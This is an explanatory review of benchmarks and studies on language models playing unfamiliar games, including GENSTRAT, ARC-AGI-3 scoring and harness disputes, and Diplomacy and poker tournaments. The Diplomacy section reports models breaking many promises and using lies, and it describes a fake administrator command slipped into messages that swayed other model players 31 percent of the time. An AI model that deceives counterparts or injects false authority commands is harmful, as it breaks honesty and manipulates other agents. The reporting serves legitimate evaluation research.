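The strengths cannot show whether models play worse at unfamiliar games. They add up to zero on any set of games, so the table would look the same if every model played worse on new games by the same amount. The nearest thing to a test compares each game with Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two small games that are standard in research. Strong models' lead grew slightly with distance from poker, whereas it should have shrunk if they won by recognizing poker. After the researchers adjusted for the five scales, distance made no difference.

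The study also measures how much a model's strength varies between games with similar scores. In an earlier abstract covering six scales and nine models, Shadarevian and colleagues reported that GPT-5 and Claude were noticeably more erratic than Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the later version, the April frontier models score between 0.08 and 0.12 on this measure, and differences below about 0.1 are too small to detect with the data. Only Llama, at 0.35, is clearly more erratic than the others.

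### Against perfect play

Ten models played both seats against the equilibrium strategy in the 27 games that the researchers could solve. The five frontier models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips a deal (95 percent interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal.

Shadarevian and colleagues then took 66,306 tournament decisions from 24 of the solved games and calculated how many chips each one gave up, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. The frontier models gave up nothing in 98 percent of their decisions on the easiest third of the games and in 93 percent on the hardest. For the weakest group, the figures were 89 and 69 percent. GPT-6 Astra gave up nothing in 99.1 percent of its decisions overall and in at least 98.6 percent in each third. The figures for the hardest third come from only two of its 16 games, because the games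 on which models differ most are too large to solve.

A player can break even against an equilibrium strategy and still be easy to exploit, as someone who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors would be. The models have a milder form of this weakness. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium requires a random choice, Astra varied its answer at only 9 percent of those points. This fits Foster's finding that models work out a mix of actions and then pick a single one. Their predictability does little harm in these games. If the rest of a model's play were perfect, an ideal opponent could gain about 0.02 chips a deal from Astra's predictability and 0.13 from that of the weakest models.

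### More thinking, and thinking about the opponent

To test the effect of the thinking budget, Shadarevian and colleagues had four models play the same deals against the same opponents at low and high settings. All four did better at the high setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.53 chips a game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.37, GPT-5.4 by 0.19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.06. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is statistically significant, and it rests on three games. A larger thinking budget plausibly helps, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

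One experiment tested whether models play better when they know their opponent's strategy. Three models wrote complete strategies, as programs, for both seats of 20 games. Other models then played against these programs, with the exact strategy added to the rulebook in only some matches. On the same deals, models earned 0.72 more chips per game when they could read the strategy, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.30. Weak and strong models seemed to benefit about equally, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a difference.

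On five solved games, each model's play was scored from 0 for the worst possible response to its opponent's strategy to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it was shown the strategy and 0.81 when it was not, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. (Values above 1 are sampling error.) Llama scored 0.53 both ways. So a frontier model that knows its opponent's strategy can exploit it almost fully, at least in a game small enough to solve.

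For the final analysis, another model gave the reasoning behind 9,778 moves separate grades from 0 to 3 for opponent modelling, reasoning about the player's own cards, and planning ahead. For opponent modelling, a response scored 0 if it ignored the opponent, 1 if it mentioned the opponent but treated them as fixed, 2 if it gave an explicit view of what the opponent would probably do, and 3 if it anticipated what the opponent expected in return.

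Reasoning that suited the game was associated with better results in two of the three cases. Each extra point for reasoning about one's own cards was associated with 1.15 more chips in the third of games with the highest information scores than in the rest. The corresponding difference for planning ahead was 0.93 chips in the games with the highest temporal contingency. Opponent modelling showed no such benefit, with a difference of 0.08 chips between the top and bottom thirds of games and a standard error of 0.21. Four grading models from three companies gave the same pattern. But these are correlations, and models will naturally talk more about the hand on moves where it decides everything. The two positive results were also not significant with the six scales that the researchers had used earlier, so they are less secure than the agreement among graders suggests.

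Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the opponent does not yet help models. But there was little opportunity for it to help in their tournament, because a model played one deal against an unnamed opponent, saw a few bets, and never met that opponent again. In their simulations, knowing which simple player the opponent was hardly changed the value of a decision in any game. The advantage from reading a program's strategy shows that knowledge of an opponent can help a lot, so the models were probably held back by a lack of evidence about their opponents.

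Astra, which ranks first overall, went wrong for this reason in a three-card game, seed 4968, where its strength is −0.95. Both players know who holds the queen, so anyone who bets against it holds a king or a jack. At equilibrium, the bettor always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama, but Llama always calls with the queen, so Astra lost six chips per bluff. Bluffing was a reasonable guess about an unknown player in a single deal, though continuing to bluff would have been a clear failure of opponent modelling if Astra had played Llama fifty times in a row and remembered the results.

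### Other new games, and the missing people

The ranking stays similar on games that were not used to produce it. The researchers generated ten more betting games and predicted each model's strength before any match. The predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. The researchers also built six different kinds of game, including a board game with hidden territory, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. Results from single games had correlations with the original ranking of between 0.66 and 0.88, and the six games together had a correlation of 0.95. The results of the six games had a lower correlation, 0.72, with LMArena, a leaderboard of general ability. Something more specific than general ability seems to carry over between games, though ten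 models is a small sample for such a claim.

In the negotiation, the stronger models claimed more of each deal for themselves, but the total value of the deals followed the models' ranking much less closely. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted contracts worth less to them than walking away.

No people played these games, so GENSTRAT can't show whether models are better or worse than humans at new betting games. In the solved games, a person could not have done measurably better against an equilibrium strategy than the frontier models did, because nobody can beat such a strategy on average when both sides play both seats. A skilled card player might still win more than the models from weak opponents. The 23 unsolved games, which include most of the hard ones, have no human or perfect score to compare with the models' results.

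In an older study that does include human scores, Costarelli and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on nine existing games with little written about their strategy. Neither model matched human performance, and in the worst case GPT-4 did worse than random play. Because both models are old, their results are weak evidence about the models in the table.

### Games written by a language model

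GENSTRAT builds its games from a stock of parts that people designed. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model, OpenAI's o1, design entire games. It wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and a working program for each. The researchers trained a separate opponent for each game by having it play against itself for a million steps. The opponent also simulates 100 continuations from the current position when choosing a move.

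Most of the games failed the checks. Verma and colleagues removed those that crashed or went on too long, then required proof that a player could win. They saved each agent at four points in its training, played the saved versions against each other, and kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80 percent of the time. The losing version became the opponent for the language models. This left 126 games, which they call gg-bench. More than a third involve choosing or manipulating numbers. In Prime Claim, for example, players take turns claiming the integers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the player's score. A composite number does too, but it also gives the rival points for its factors.

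Each model received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and played 30 matches of every game.

| Model | Average win rate on gg-bench (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5 |
| o3-mini | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5 |
| o1 | 36.3 |

The three reasoning models won more than three times as often as the other models, but o1 lost most matches of the games it had written. In one of these games, Cross Over, each side moves pieces along a track and tries to invade the other's territory. In one match, o1 moved a piece to where the agent could capture it, recaptured, and left its own end of the track undefended. It also left one piece idle throughout the match.

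The stronger saved agents beat the same opponents 91 percent of the time, but this is not a fair target for the language models. Those agents had practised each game at length, while the language models had only the rulebook, and the researchers had picked each pair of agents for its lopsided results. Verma and colleagues played ten of the games themselves to check the programs, but they report no human win rate, so 36 percent could be poor or quite good for a first attempt. The newest models tested were also from early 2025. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model in both studies, came last by a wide margin in GENSTRAT's tournament as well, so current leading models would probably do much better on gg-bench.

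A game with new rules can also pose a familiar kind of problem. In Isolation, another of the games, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, but can't claim a square next to one already claimed. Whoever makes the last legal move wins. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. This strategy is standard in books of mathematical puzzles, and a model that has learned it only needs to recognize that it applies.

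### Judging a game before playing it

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on 121 two-player board games, most of them unpublished variants of tic-tac-toe. In one, the board is 10 by 10, four in a row wins, and the second player places two pieces on their first turn. More than 450 people judged the games without playing them. The questions were how a game would probably turn out, which shows whether it is fair, and how much fun it would be. About 20 people answered each question for each game, and language models answered the same questions 20 times per game.

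The researchers could estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games, each either a win for one side or a draw. The table shows how much of the variation in these results each judge's average answers accounted for (R²), and how often the answers were close to the right result.

| Judge | R² with perfect play | Close to the right result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 69 |
| GPT-4, with written steps | 0.38 | 59 |
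| o1 | 0.50 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 84 |
| o3 | 0.71 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88 |
| A game-playing search program | 0.89 | 91 |

By this measure, three models from 2025 judged unfamiliar games better than people did. The people were beginners, and all of the games belong to one narrow family in which the familiar habit of looking for a quick forced win helps a lot. Even so, the test compared models and people directly on invented games.

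From GPT-4 to o1 to o3, OpenAI's models came closer both to perfect play and to human judgments. GPT-5 came closer still to perfect play but agreed less with people than o3 did. Human judgments have an R² of 0.62 with perfect play, so a flawless judge would agree with people only about that well, whereas one half of the participants predicted the other half with an R² of 0.82. Beyond a certain point, therefore, a model that gets better at the game gets worse at imitating beginners. Collins and colleagues could instruct o3 to judge more like a perfect player, but had more trouble getting GPT-5 to judge like a novice. That could matter to a designer who wants to know whether ordinary players will find a new game fair.

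There is no correct answer to how fun a game is. Reasoning models generally came closer to human ratings of fun than other models did, but newer ones were not consistently better than older ones. Nearly all of the written reasoning that Collins and colleagues could inspect mentioned challenge and strategic depth. Models differed more in how often they considered a game's balance when judging fun. Llama 3.1 70B mentioned it in 48 percent of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 86 percent.

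The models generally wrote far less reasoning when judging whether a game was fun than when judging whether it was fair, although fun is the vaguer question. They did not write measurably more on either question for games that differed more from tic-tac-toe. In its visible reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes played out a few moves of a game, but more often it compared the game to one it already knew or tried to calculate the result directly.

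## How well do models learn an unfamiliar game by playing it?

In GENSTRAT's tournament, the models read a complete rulebook before their first move. A player without a rulebook can find out only by acting what the controls do, how the objects on the screen behave and what counts as winning. Early moves therefore also supply information, and a move that brings the player no closer to winning may still be worth making. The player also has to form guesses, drop the ones that fail, and remember the rest over dozens or hundreds of moves. A model that works out the consequences of stated rules well could still be bad at learning a game this way.

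### What the player sees in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games that test how well a player learns an unfamiliar game by playing it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released them in March 2026 and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move, or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable pictures. Their designers assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals.

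ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* briefly describes a few of the games. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, selecting certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured mechanisms, and the player has to discover which cell does what before it can plan.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except in the opening levels, where they tolerated some luck. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and deliberately easier. The foundation uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its own competition.

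### How the scoring works

For each level that a system completes, the foundation compares the number of actions it took, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs five times as many gets 4 percent. Beyond that, the foundation ends the attempt. The 1.15 limits the reward for beating the baseline. (According to the paper's text, a level can earn at most 115 percent, but the formula as printed allows 132.)

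Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first to 5 for the last and total 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and third, which earns 0.25 on each, and then gets stuck. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15 percent. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of completed levels, here 6/15 or 40 percent, so a model can't make up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the others.

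Only actions that affect the game are counted. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can therefore think for as long as it likes between moves without penalty. The human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game.

The baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. When the foundation states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. For each level, the baseline is a middle value among the people who completed that level, so those who gave up don't affect it. A score of 100 percent therefore means matching a typical successful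 player on every level, which is probably better than most of the testers managed. But the foundation paid testers a $5 bonus for each game they finished, however many moves they took, so they had little reason to keep their move counts low.

### Six months of scores

At the release in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.50 percent, according to the paper's April revision. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 percent, GPT-5.4 0.20 and Grok 4.20 0.10. A model that matched the baseline on the first level of a five-level game and got no further would score 6.7 percent for that game, so Opus 4.6 could have earned its average by doing this in one of every 13 games and completing nothing else. Simple search had done better on an earlier set of games. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture scored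 12.58 percent on three hidden games, largely by trying as many actions as it could.

Scores hardly changed between the release and July. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent, a figure that Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* also cites. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that OpenAI's new model received scores of both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on September 3.

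### Why Astra has two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses. Each move in an ARC-AGI-3 game requires a new request to the model, and the harness determines what carries over from earlier moves. The Standard harness keeps the notes that the model writes in its visible replies, but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built to retain context between requests. With Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one move to the next. It also condenses the older parts of long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction.

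The dispute over these features began in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official test. OpenAI replied with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings are retained reasoning and compaction. In one game it describes, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with both settings on. ARC Prize answered that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons between companies fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface with fewer features than Anthropic's. If it did, the official test was somewhat less neutral than ARC Prize intended, and the setup explains part of the gap between Sol and Opus 5.

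With Astra, ARC Prize published scores from both harnesses, at six settings of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter's 99.9 percent run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness's 62.7 percent run, presumably because the adapter keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so the model doesn't have to repeat it.

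In the Standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on the low setting does some of that work in hidden text, which the harness discards. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, but it would fit OpenAI's complaint.

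The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, which news coverage often compared, come from different harnesses. It also acknowledges that The Next Web's own launch report made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent, which is still a very large rise for two models from the same summer.

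The Standard figure is better for ranking models from different companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. But the 99.9 percent figure is better evidence of whether Astra can learn a new game at all, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and a harness that takes this memory away gives the model a handicap they didn't have.

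Neither harness contains advice about particular games, unlike the hand-built harnesses that researchers tried before the release. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0 with or without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that such engineering does not transfer to unseen games. Strands Agents' self-reported score of 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5, using its own harness, is hard to compare with either of Astra's. High scores on the public games in particular mean little, and to show this the foundation released a program that gets 100 percent on them by replaying human moves.

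The foundation also took the Duke result to mean that models could perceive the grids well enough, since a better harness was enough to solve some games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that perception, not planning, determines the scores. If that is right, the low scores of early 2026 may reflect trouble reading a grid of numbers more than an inability to learn rules.

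### What Astra did, and what the score leaves out

The notes Astra kept on the Standard harness give some idea of how it learned. It developed a compressed notation for each game, recording where objects were, which cell operated which mechanism, and what sequence of changes it planned next. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For the maze with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find paths, one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

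On the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that models that finally solved the games would still need far more exploration than people. The finding suggests that Astra's score of 62.7 percent averages games it worked out and games where it got stuck, rather than reflecting mediocre play in every game.

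The 99.9 percent run cost about $342 per game across 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

It is hard to know how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. The private games have little in common with the public ones, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized them, but it may have practised on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Those use grids of numbers that stand for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 named the right colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned them. A developer could generate many games like the new ones and train a model on them. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't address this possibility.

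The games in ARC-AGI-3 also lack rival players who try to guess the player's plan or hide their own. A patrol in a maze, for example, follows fixed rules, so a player who watches it long enough can predict it exactly. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures exploration and planning, which strategic reasoning under unknown rules requires, but hardly any opponent modelling. Astra's bluffs against Llama in GENSTRAT went wrong because it lacked information about Llama, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether Astra can gather such information.

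### The argument that unseen games defeat language models

In spring 2026, Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues argued that a language model playing a game it has not seen before faces "almost certain failure", as quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Togelius said of language models' performance, "They absolutely suck. All of them", in an interview for NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* He also co-authored a test of this, *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), in which GPT-4o-mini played 118 small video games and failed most of their levels.

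NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarizes the reasons Togelius and colleagues give. Systems trained by trial and error on a single game can reach superhuman play, but may fail when someone changes the colours or moves an object. Programs that plan ahead, as in chess, need a fast and accurate simulation, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models learn from text rather than sequences of game states and actions, and have no good way to build up knowledge over long periods of play. When they succeed at a well-known game, it is often because engineers have added software that reads the screen, manages memory and carries out moves. People, by contrast, bring years of experience with objects and places to a new game, and designers build games around human intuition.

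The general claim that language models fail at unseen games was accurate in March 2026, at least for ARC-AGI-3, but by September it no longer was. Astra got nearly full marks on the 55 private games with one harness, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, it had not seen any of them before.

Togelius and colleagues stressed that models were bad at accumulating knowledge during play, and Astra's score did depend heavily on how much of its own thinking it could keep. They expected that a solution would probably require new kinds of model, but Astra's result came from a stronger language model and a harness that saved its reasoning.

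The test they propose is much harder than ARC-AGI-3. A system would have to win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store without having trained on any of them, in about as much playing time as a person needs, which may be tens of hours. Many of those games run in real time, and some have no clear goal. ARC-AGI-3 games don't change while the player thinks, and people usually finished or abandoned them within minutes. ARC Prize describes the games' rules and goals as deterministic and closed-ended, and does not claim that Astra's score makes it a general AI.

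*AI GameStore* (2026) comes closest to the proposed test. It uses 100 games modelled on those in the App Store and Steam charts, and the best models scored less than a tenth of the human average on most of them. Those results date from February, a month before the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50 percent, so they are weak evidence of how Opus 5 or Astra would do. Togelius and colleagues may still be right about popular commercial games.

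### Getting better over many matches

ARC-AGI-3 measures what a player learns when first encountering a game. People also improve by playing a game repeatedly, and against an opponent this often means giving up a tempting habit. In Othello, where players capture discs by trapping them between their own, beginners like to capture as many as possible on every move. More experienced players know that this can leave them with few good moves later.

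Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, looked for such changes in people and language agents. The 32 human participants, who included master's and doctoral students, played 709 games in all. Twelve played Four in a Row, eleven played Othello on a 6-by-6 board, and nine played CircleCat, in which the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge. The first two games have a real opponent, but CircleCat is more of a spatial puzzle, and Guo and colleagues say it does not test opponent modelling.

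For each game, they defined a greedy move that a beginner might choose, such as flipping the most discs or placing a wall right beside the cat. A program then gave every legal move a value V, and the researchers converted the values into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = exp(V(a)/τ) / [sum over all legal moves b of exp(V(b)/τ)]

Here τ (tau) is a scaling constant, unrelated to the depth measure of the same name in Jia and colleagues' study. A player's score for a move is P of the chosen move minus P of the greedy one. For example, if three legal moves have values of 2, 1 and 0, the greedy move is the worst, and τ is 1, then the values of P are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Choosing the best move scores 0.58, the middle one 0.15, and the greedy one zero. A second measure is how often the player finds a better move in positions where the greedy move is clearly bad.

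On both measures, the typical participant improved within the first ten games. Between their first three games and their last three, all 12 Four in a Row players agreed more often with a program that plays the game perfectly, and 11 of them got better in the positions where the choice mattered most. Ten of the 11 Othello players also improved in such positions. In CircleCat, all nine got better at lengthening the cat's escape route and closing off exits. The weakest result was in Othello, where 7 of 11 players got better at keeping more moves available than their opponent. If each player were equally likely to get better or worse, seven or more would improve about 27 percent of the time.

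Better moves rarely led to more wins. The median player's win rate rose from 0 to 10 percent in Four in a Row, but stayed at 0 in Othello and at 20 percent in CircleCat. The comparison is crude because it compares the first ten games with the last ten, and for someone who played the minimum of 11, nine games fall in both groups. Still, it is fair to conclude that the participants learned to play more sensibly, though there is little evidence that they learned to win.

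The researchers tested four designs for a self-improving agent: CEL, EvoTest, EvolveR and ReasoningBank. These don't retrain the language model. After each game they store lessons as text, such as rules, strategies or reflections on what went wrong, for the model to use in the next one. All four sometimes improved for a stretch, then lost the gain. EvolveR won 10 percent of its first ten games in both Four in a Row and CircleCat, and none of its last ten. The other three agents won none in either period. (The main text gives 128 games per agent and the appendix 75.)

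The agents recorded useful advice, but it had little effect on their play. Before its 50th game of CircleCat, CEL had already written that it should close gaps that several escape routes share. In that game, it waited until the cat was next to the top edge and lost. It added to its notes, then lost the next game in almost the same way. In Four in a Row, CEL misjudged the position, announced a winning move that didn't win, and went on to lose. In one Othello endgame, ReasoningBank wrote that it had to preserve its future moves because it had run out of them in the previous game. It then ran out again. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents learn the vocabulary of strategy more readily than the procedures for applying it.

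The paper doesn't name the language model inside the agents, so it is unclear how far its findings apply to current models. A model that can't tell where a piece will land in Four in a Row may simply be weak, and better notes would not help it much. Four in a Row and Othello are also familiar games with stated rules, so the study is more about learning from experience than handling unfamiliar games.

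*Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) meets both objections. It withholds the rules of its games, and it names its model, Claude Opus 5, which played in two setups, one of them EvoTest. The best student's top score was higher than any agent's. The top three students also varied their play more than the agents did. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, the similarity between consecutive attempts averaged 0.54 for these students and 0.66 for the agents. After a worse attempt, the students set a new personal best on the next one 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the agents. Agents did better where success required long sequences of actions or exact calculation, and students did better where it required finding a new strategy. Some of the students' advantage comes from selection, though, because the top three were chosen for their high scores. A typical student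 may not have recovered from a bad attempt more often than the agents did.

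## How well do models do in long contests and business simulations?

In a long contest, an early mistake may not show until it is too late to correct, whereas an agent that loses a game of Othello can start the next one with a clean board. A plan also has to hold up over hundreds of later decisions. Researchers have tested models in long games against live rivals and in two simulations, one of running a battery company and one of betting over a football season. In the simulations, programmed rules replace most of the opposition. Results from the games only show how models compare with one another, but the simulations also have human scores.

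### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. Whoever holds 18 wins. Each turn, the players exchange messages, privately or with everyone, and then submit orders at the same time. An attack often needs support from an ally's unit, but players can break their promises.

Meta's Cicero reached human-level play at Diplomacy in 2022, but it combined a language model with a separate planner and had trained on games between people. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models without any such training. Their harness turns the board into text. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring territories and the nearest enemies and supply centres. It also lists every legal order and gives the model a private diary.

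The tested model always plays France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. It plays 20 games that end in 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of messages before each set of moves. The score is the last year the player is still on the board, plus its supply centres, plus the years left if it wins early. A player who reaches 1925 with 10 centres scores 1925 + 10 = 1935, and one who wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 1925 + 18 + 10 = 1953. Since a year of survival counts as much as a supply centre, a cautious player can do fairly well without threatening to win.

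Larger models generally scored higher, though many of their confidence intervals overlap. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both from 2025, scored highest. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid, even though the models had been shown the legal orders.

o3 led Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points when players could negotiate, but by 3.1 points when Duffy and colleagues removed the messages. Other players had rated their relations with o3 unusually highly for a power of its size, so the researchers suggest that these good relations held o3 back from taking its allies' territory. The evidence for this is thin, because the change in o3's lead is smaller than its standard error, as calculated from the reported p-values.

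The researchers also counted broken promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another checked them against the orders that followed. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 percent. The models broke 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral, but 66 to 76 percent of their promises to support another player's unit. Duffy and colleagues infer that models keep the promises that require little sacrifice. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes rather than deliberate, though. A support order has to name the right units and territories, the models often wrote invalid orders, and the second copy of GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

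In another experiment, the other powers, all played by copies of Mistral Small, considered Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over with a prescribed method. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy hardly ever worked. Lies worked in 11 percent of attempts, and a fake command from an administrator, inserted into a diplomatic message, worked in 31 percent. A command like that wouldn't fool a human opponent for long, so success against other models may not predict success against people.

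The wording of the instructions had a large effect on play. Under a plain prompt, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 59 percent of the time. The most aggressive of three rewritten prompts, which told the model that holding had a win rate of zero, cut this to 24 percent. With the same prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three. The main ranking used plain prompts, so it partly measures how boldly each model plays without being told to.

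### Poker and Werewolf

Game Arena is a platform where Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, have models play games against each other. It started with chess and added poker and Werewolf in early 2026. In Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them through discussion and votes. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in all three games, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. These rankings predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show which model would lead now.

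A different model came first in a separate poker test, Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), in which 17 models played 20,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, ten to a table. Each game lasted 100 hands. Models kept their chips between hands, and any that ran out were eliminated. Ratings start at 1,000 and rise or fall with each model's finishing position. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 led with a rating of 1,131.8 and Gemini 3 Flash came third. GPT-5.1 ranked seven places below its predecessor, GPT-5.

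Luck strongly affects results like these. Vals AI found that a model could finish first in one seating and be eliminated early in another. To reduce this effect, the initial tournament played each of ten sets of shuffles with ten different seatings. Even so, a fall of seven places between two versions of the same model may be partly due to chance.

A poker hand that Vals AI published shows that a model can do well despite faulty reasoning. Several models received the same pair of aces in different games, and their results ranged from a loss of 72 chips to a gain of 467. The model that gained the most bet 150 chips, which it described as about a third of its stack. By its own count it had 209 chips, so the bet was 72 percent of them.

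No single style of play dominated. GPT-5.2 played many hands with steady aggression, while Gemini 3 Flash did well by playing few hands and betting cautiously. Llama 4 Maverick did badly; it entered many hands, seldom raised, and often folded after putting chips in. The models kept a record of earlier hands, so they had more chance to learn about their opponents than in GENSTRAT's single deals. Vals AI names adaptation as one of its aims, but its published figures show how each model played on average, not whether it adjusted to a particular opponent.

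Neither poker table includes human players, and neither do the Werewolf and Diplomacy results. First place shows that a model beat other models, some of them weak, and a skilled person might still beat all of them.

### A threat the agent did not look for

In CivBench, models play Civilization VI, a computer game in which players build a civilization over several hundred turns. The game offers six ways to win, including science, religion, culture and conquest. CivBench's creator, who works on AI for governments, had earlier written a quiz of 3,497 questions about British law and parliamentary procedure. GPT-5 scored 99.26 percent, which convinced the creator that the quiz tested recall. Civilization seemed a better test of decisions whose effects build up over time.

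*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes a game in which the agent, apparently a Claude model, noticed the spread of French culture too late to stop it peacefully. The agent had seemed to be winning, with the strongest trade network, allies on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading into every city on the map for about a hundred turns. The agent destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons on turn 305, but France still won the game.

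A person playing Civilization automatically sees the map, the moving units and the warning banners, but the agent had to request each kind of information through one of 76 separate tools. A request for an overview returned four lines of text about its turn, money, research and cities. An enemy soldier two tiles from a city appeared only if the agent also asked for a list of units. The agent could not see anything it did not ask about, which the creator calls the sensorium effect.

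This makes it hard to tell how much of the defeat was a failure of strategy. A better interface would have shown the agent more, but deciding what to check is part of playing well, and a player who knows that rivals can win through culture has a reason to check theirs. In another game, the agent built a strong lead in science while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them. The creator chose both games as illustrations, so they cannot show how often agents miss such threats.

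### Running a battery company

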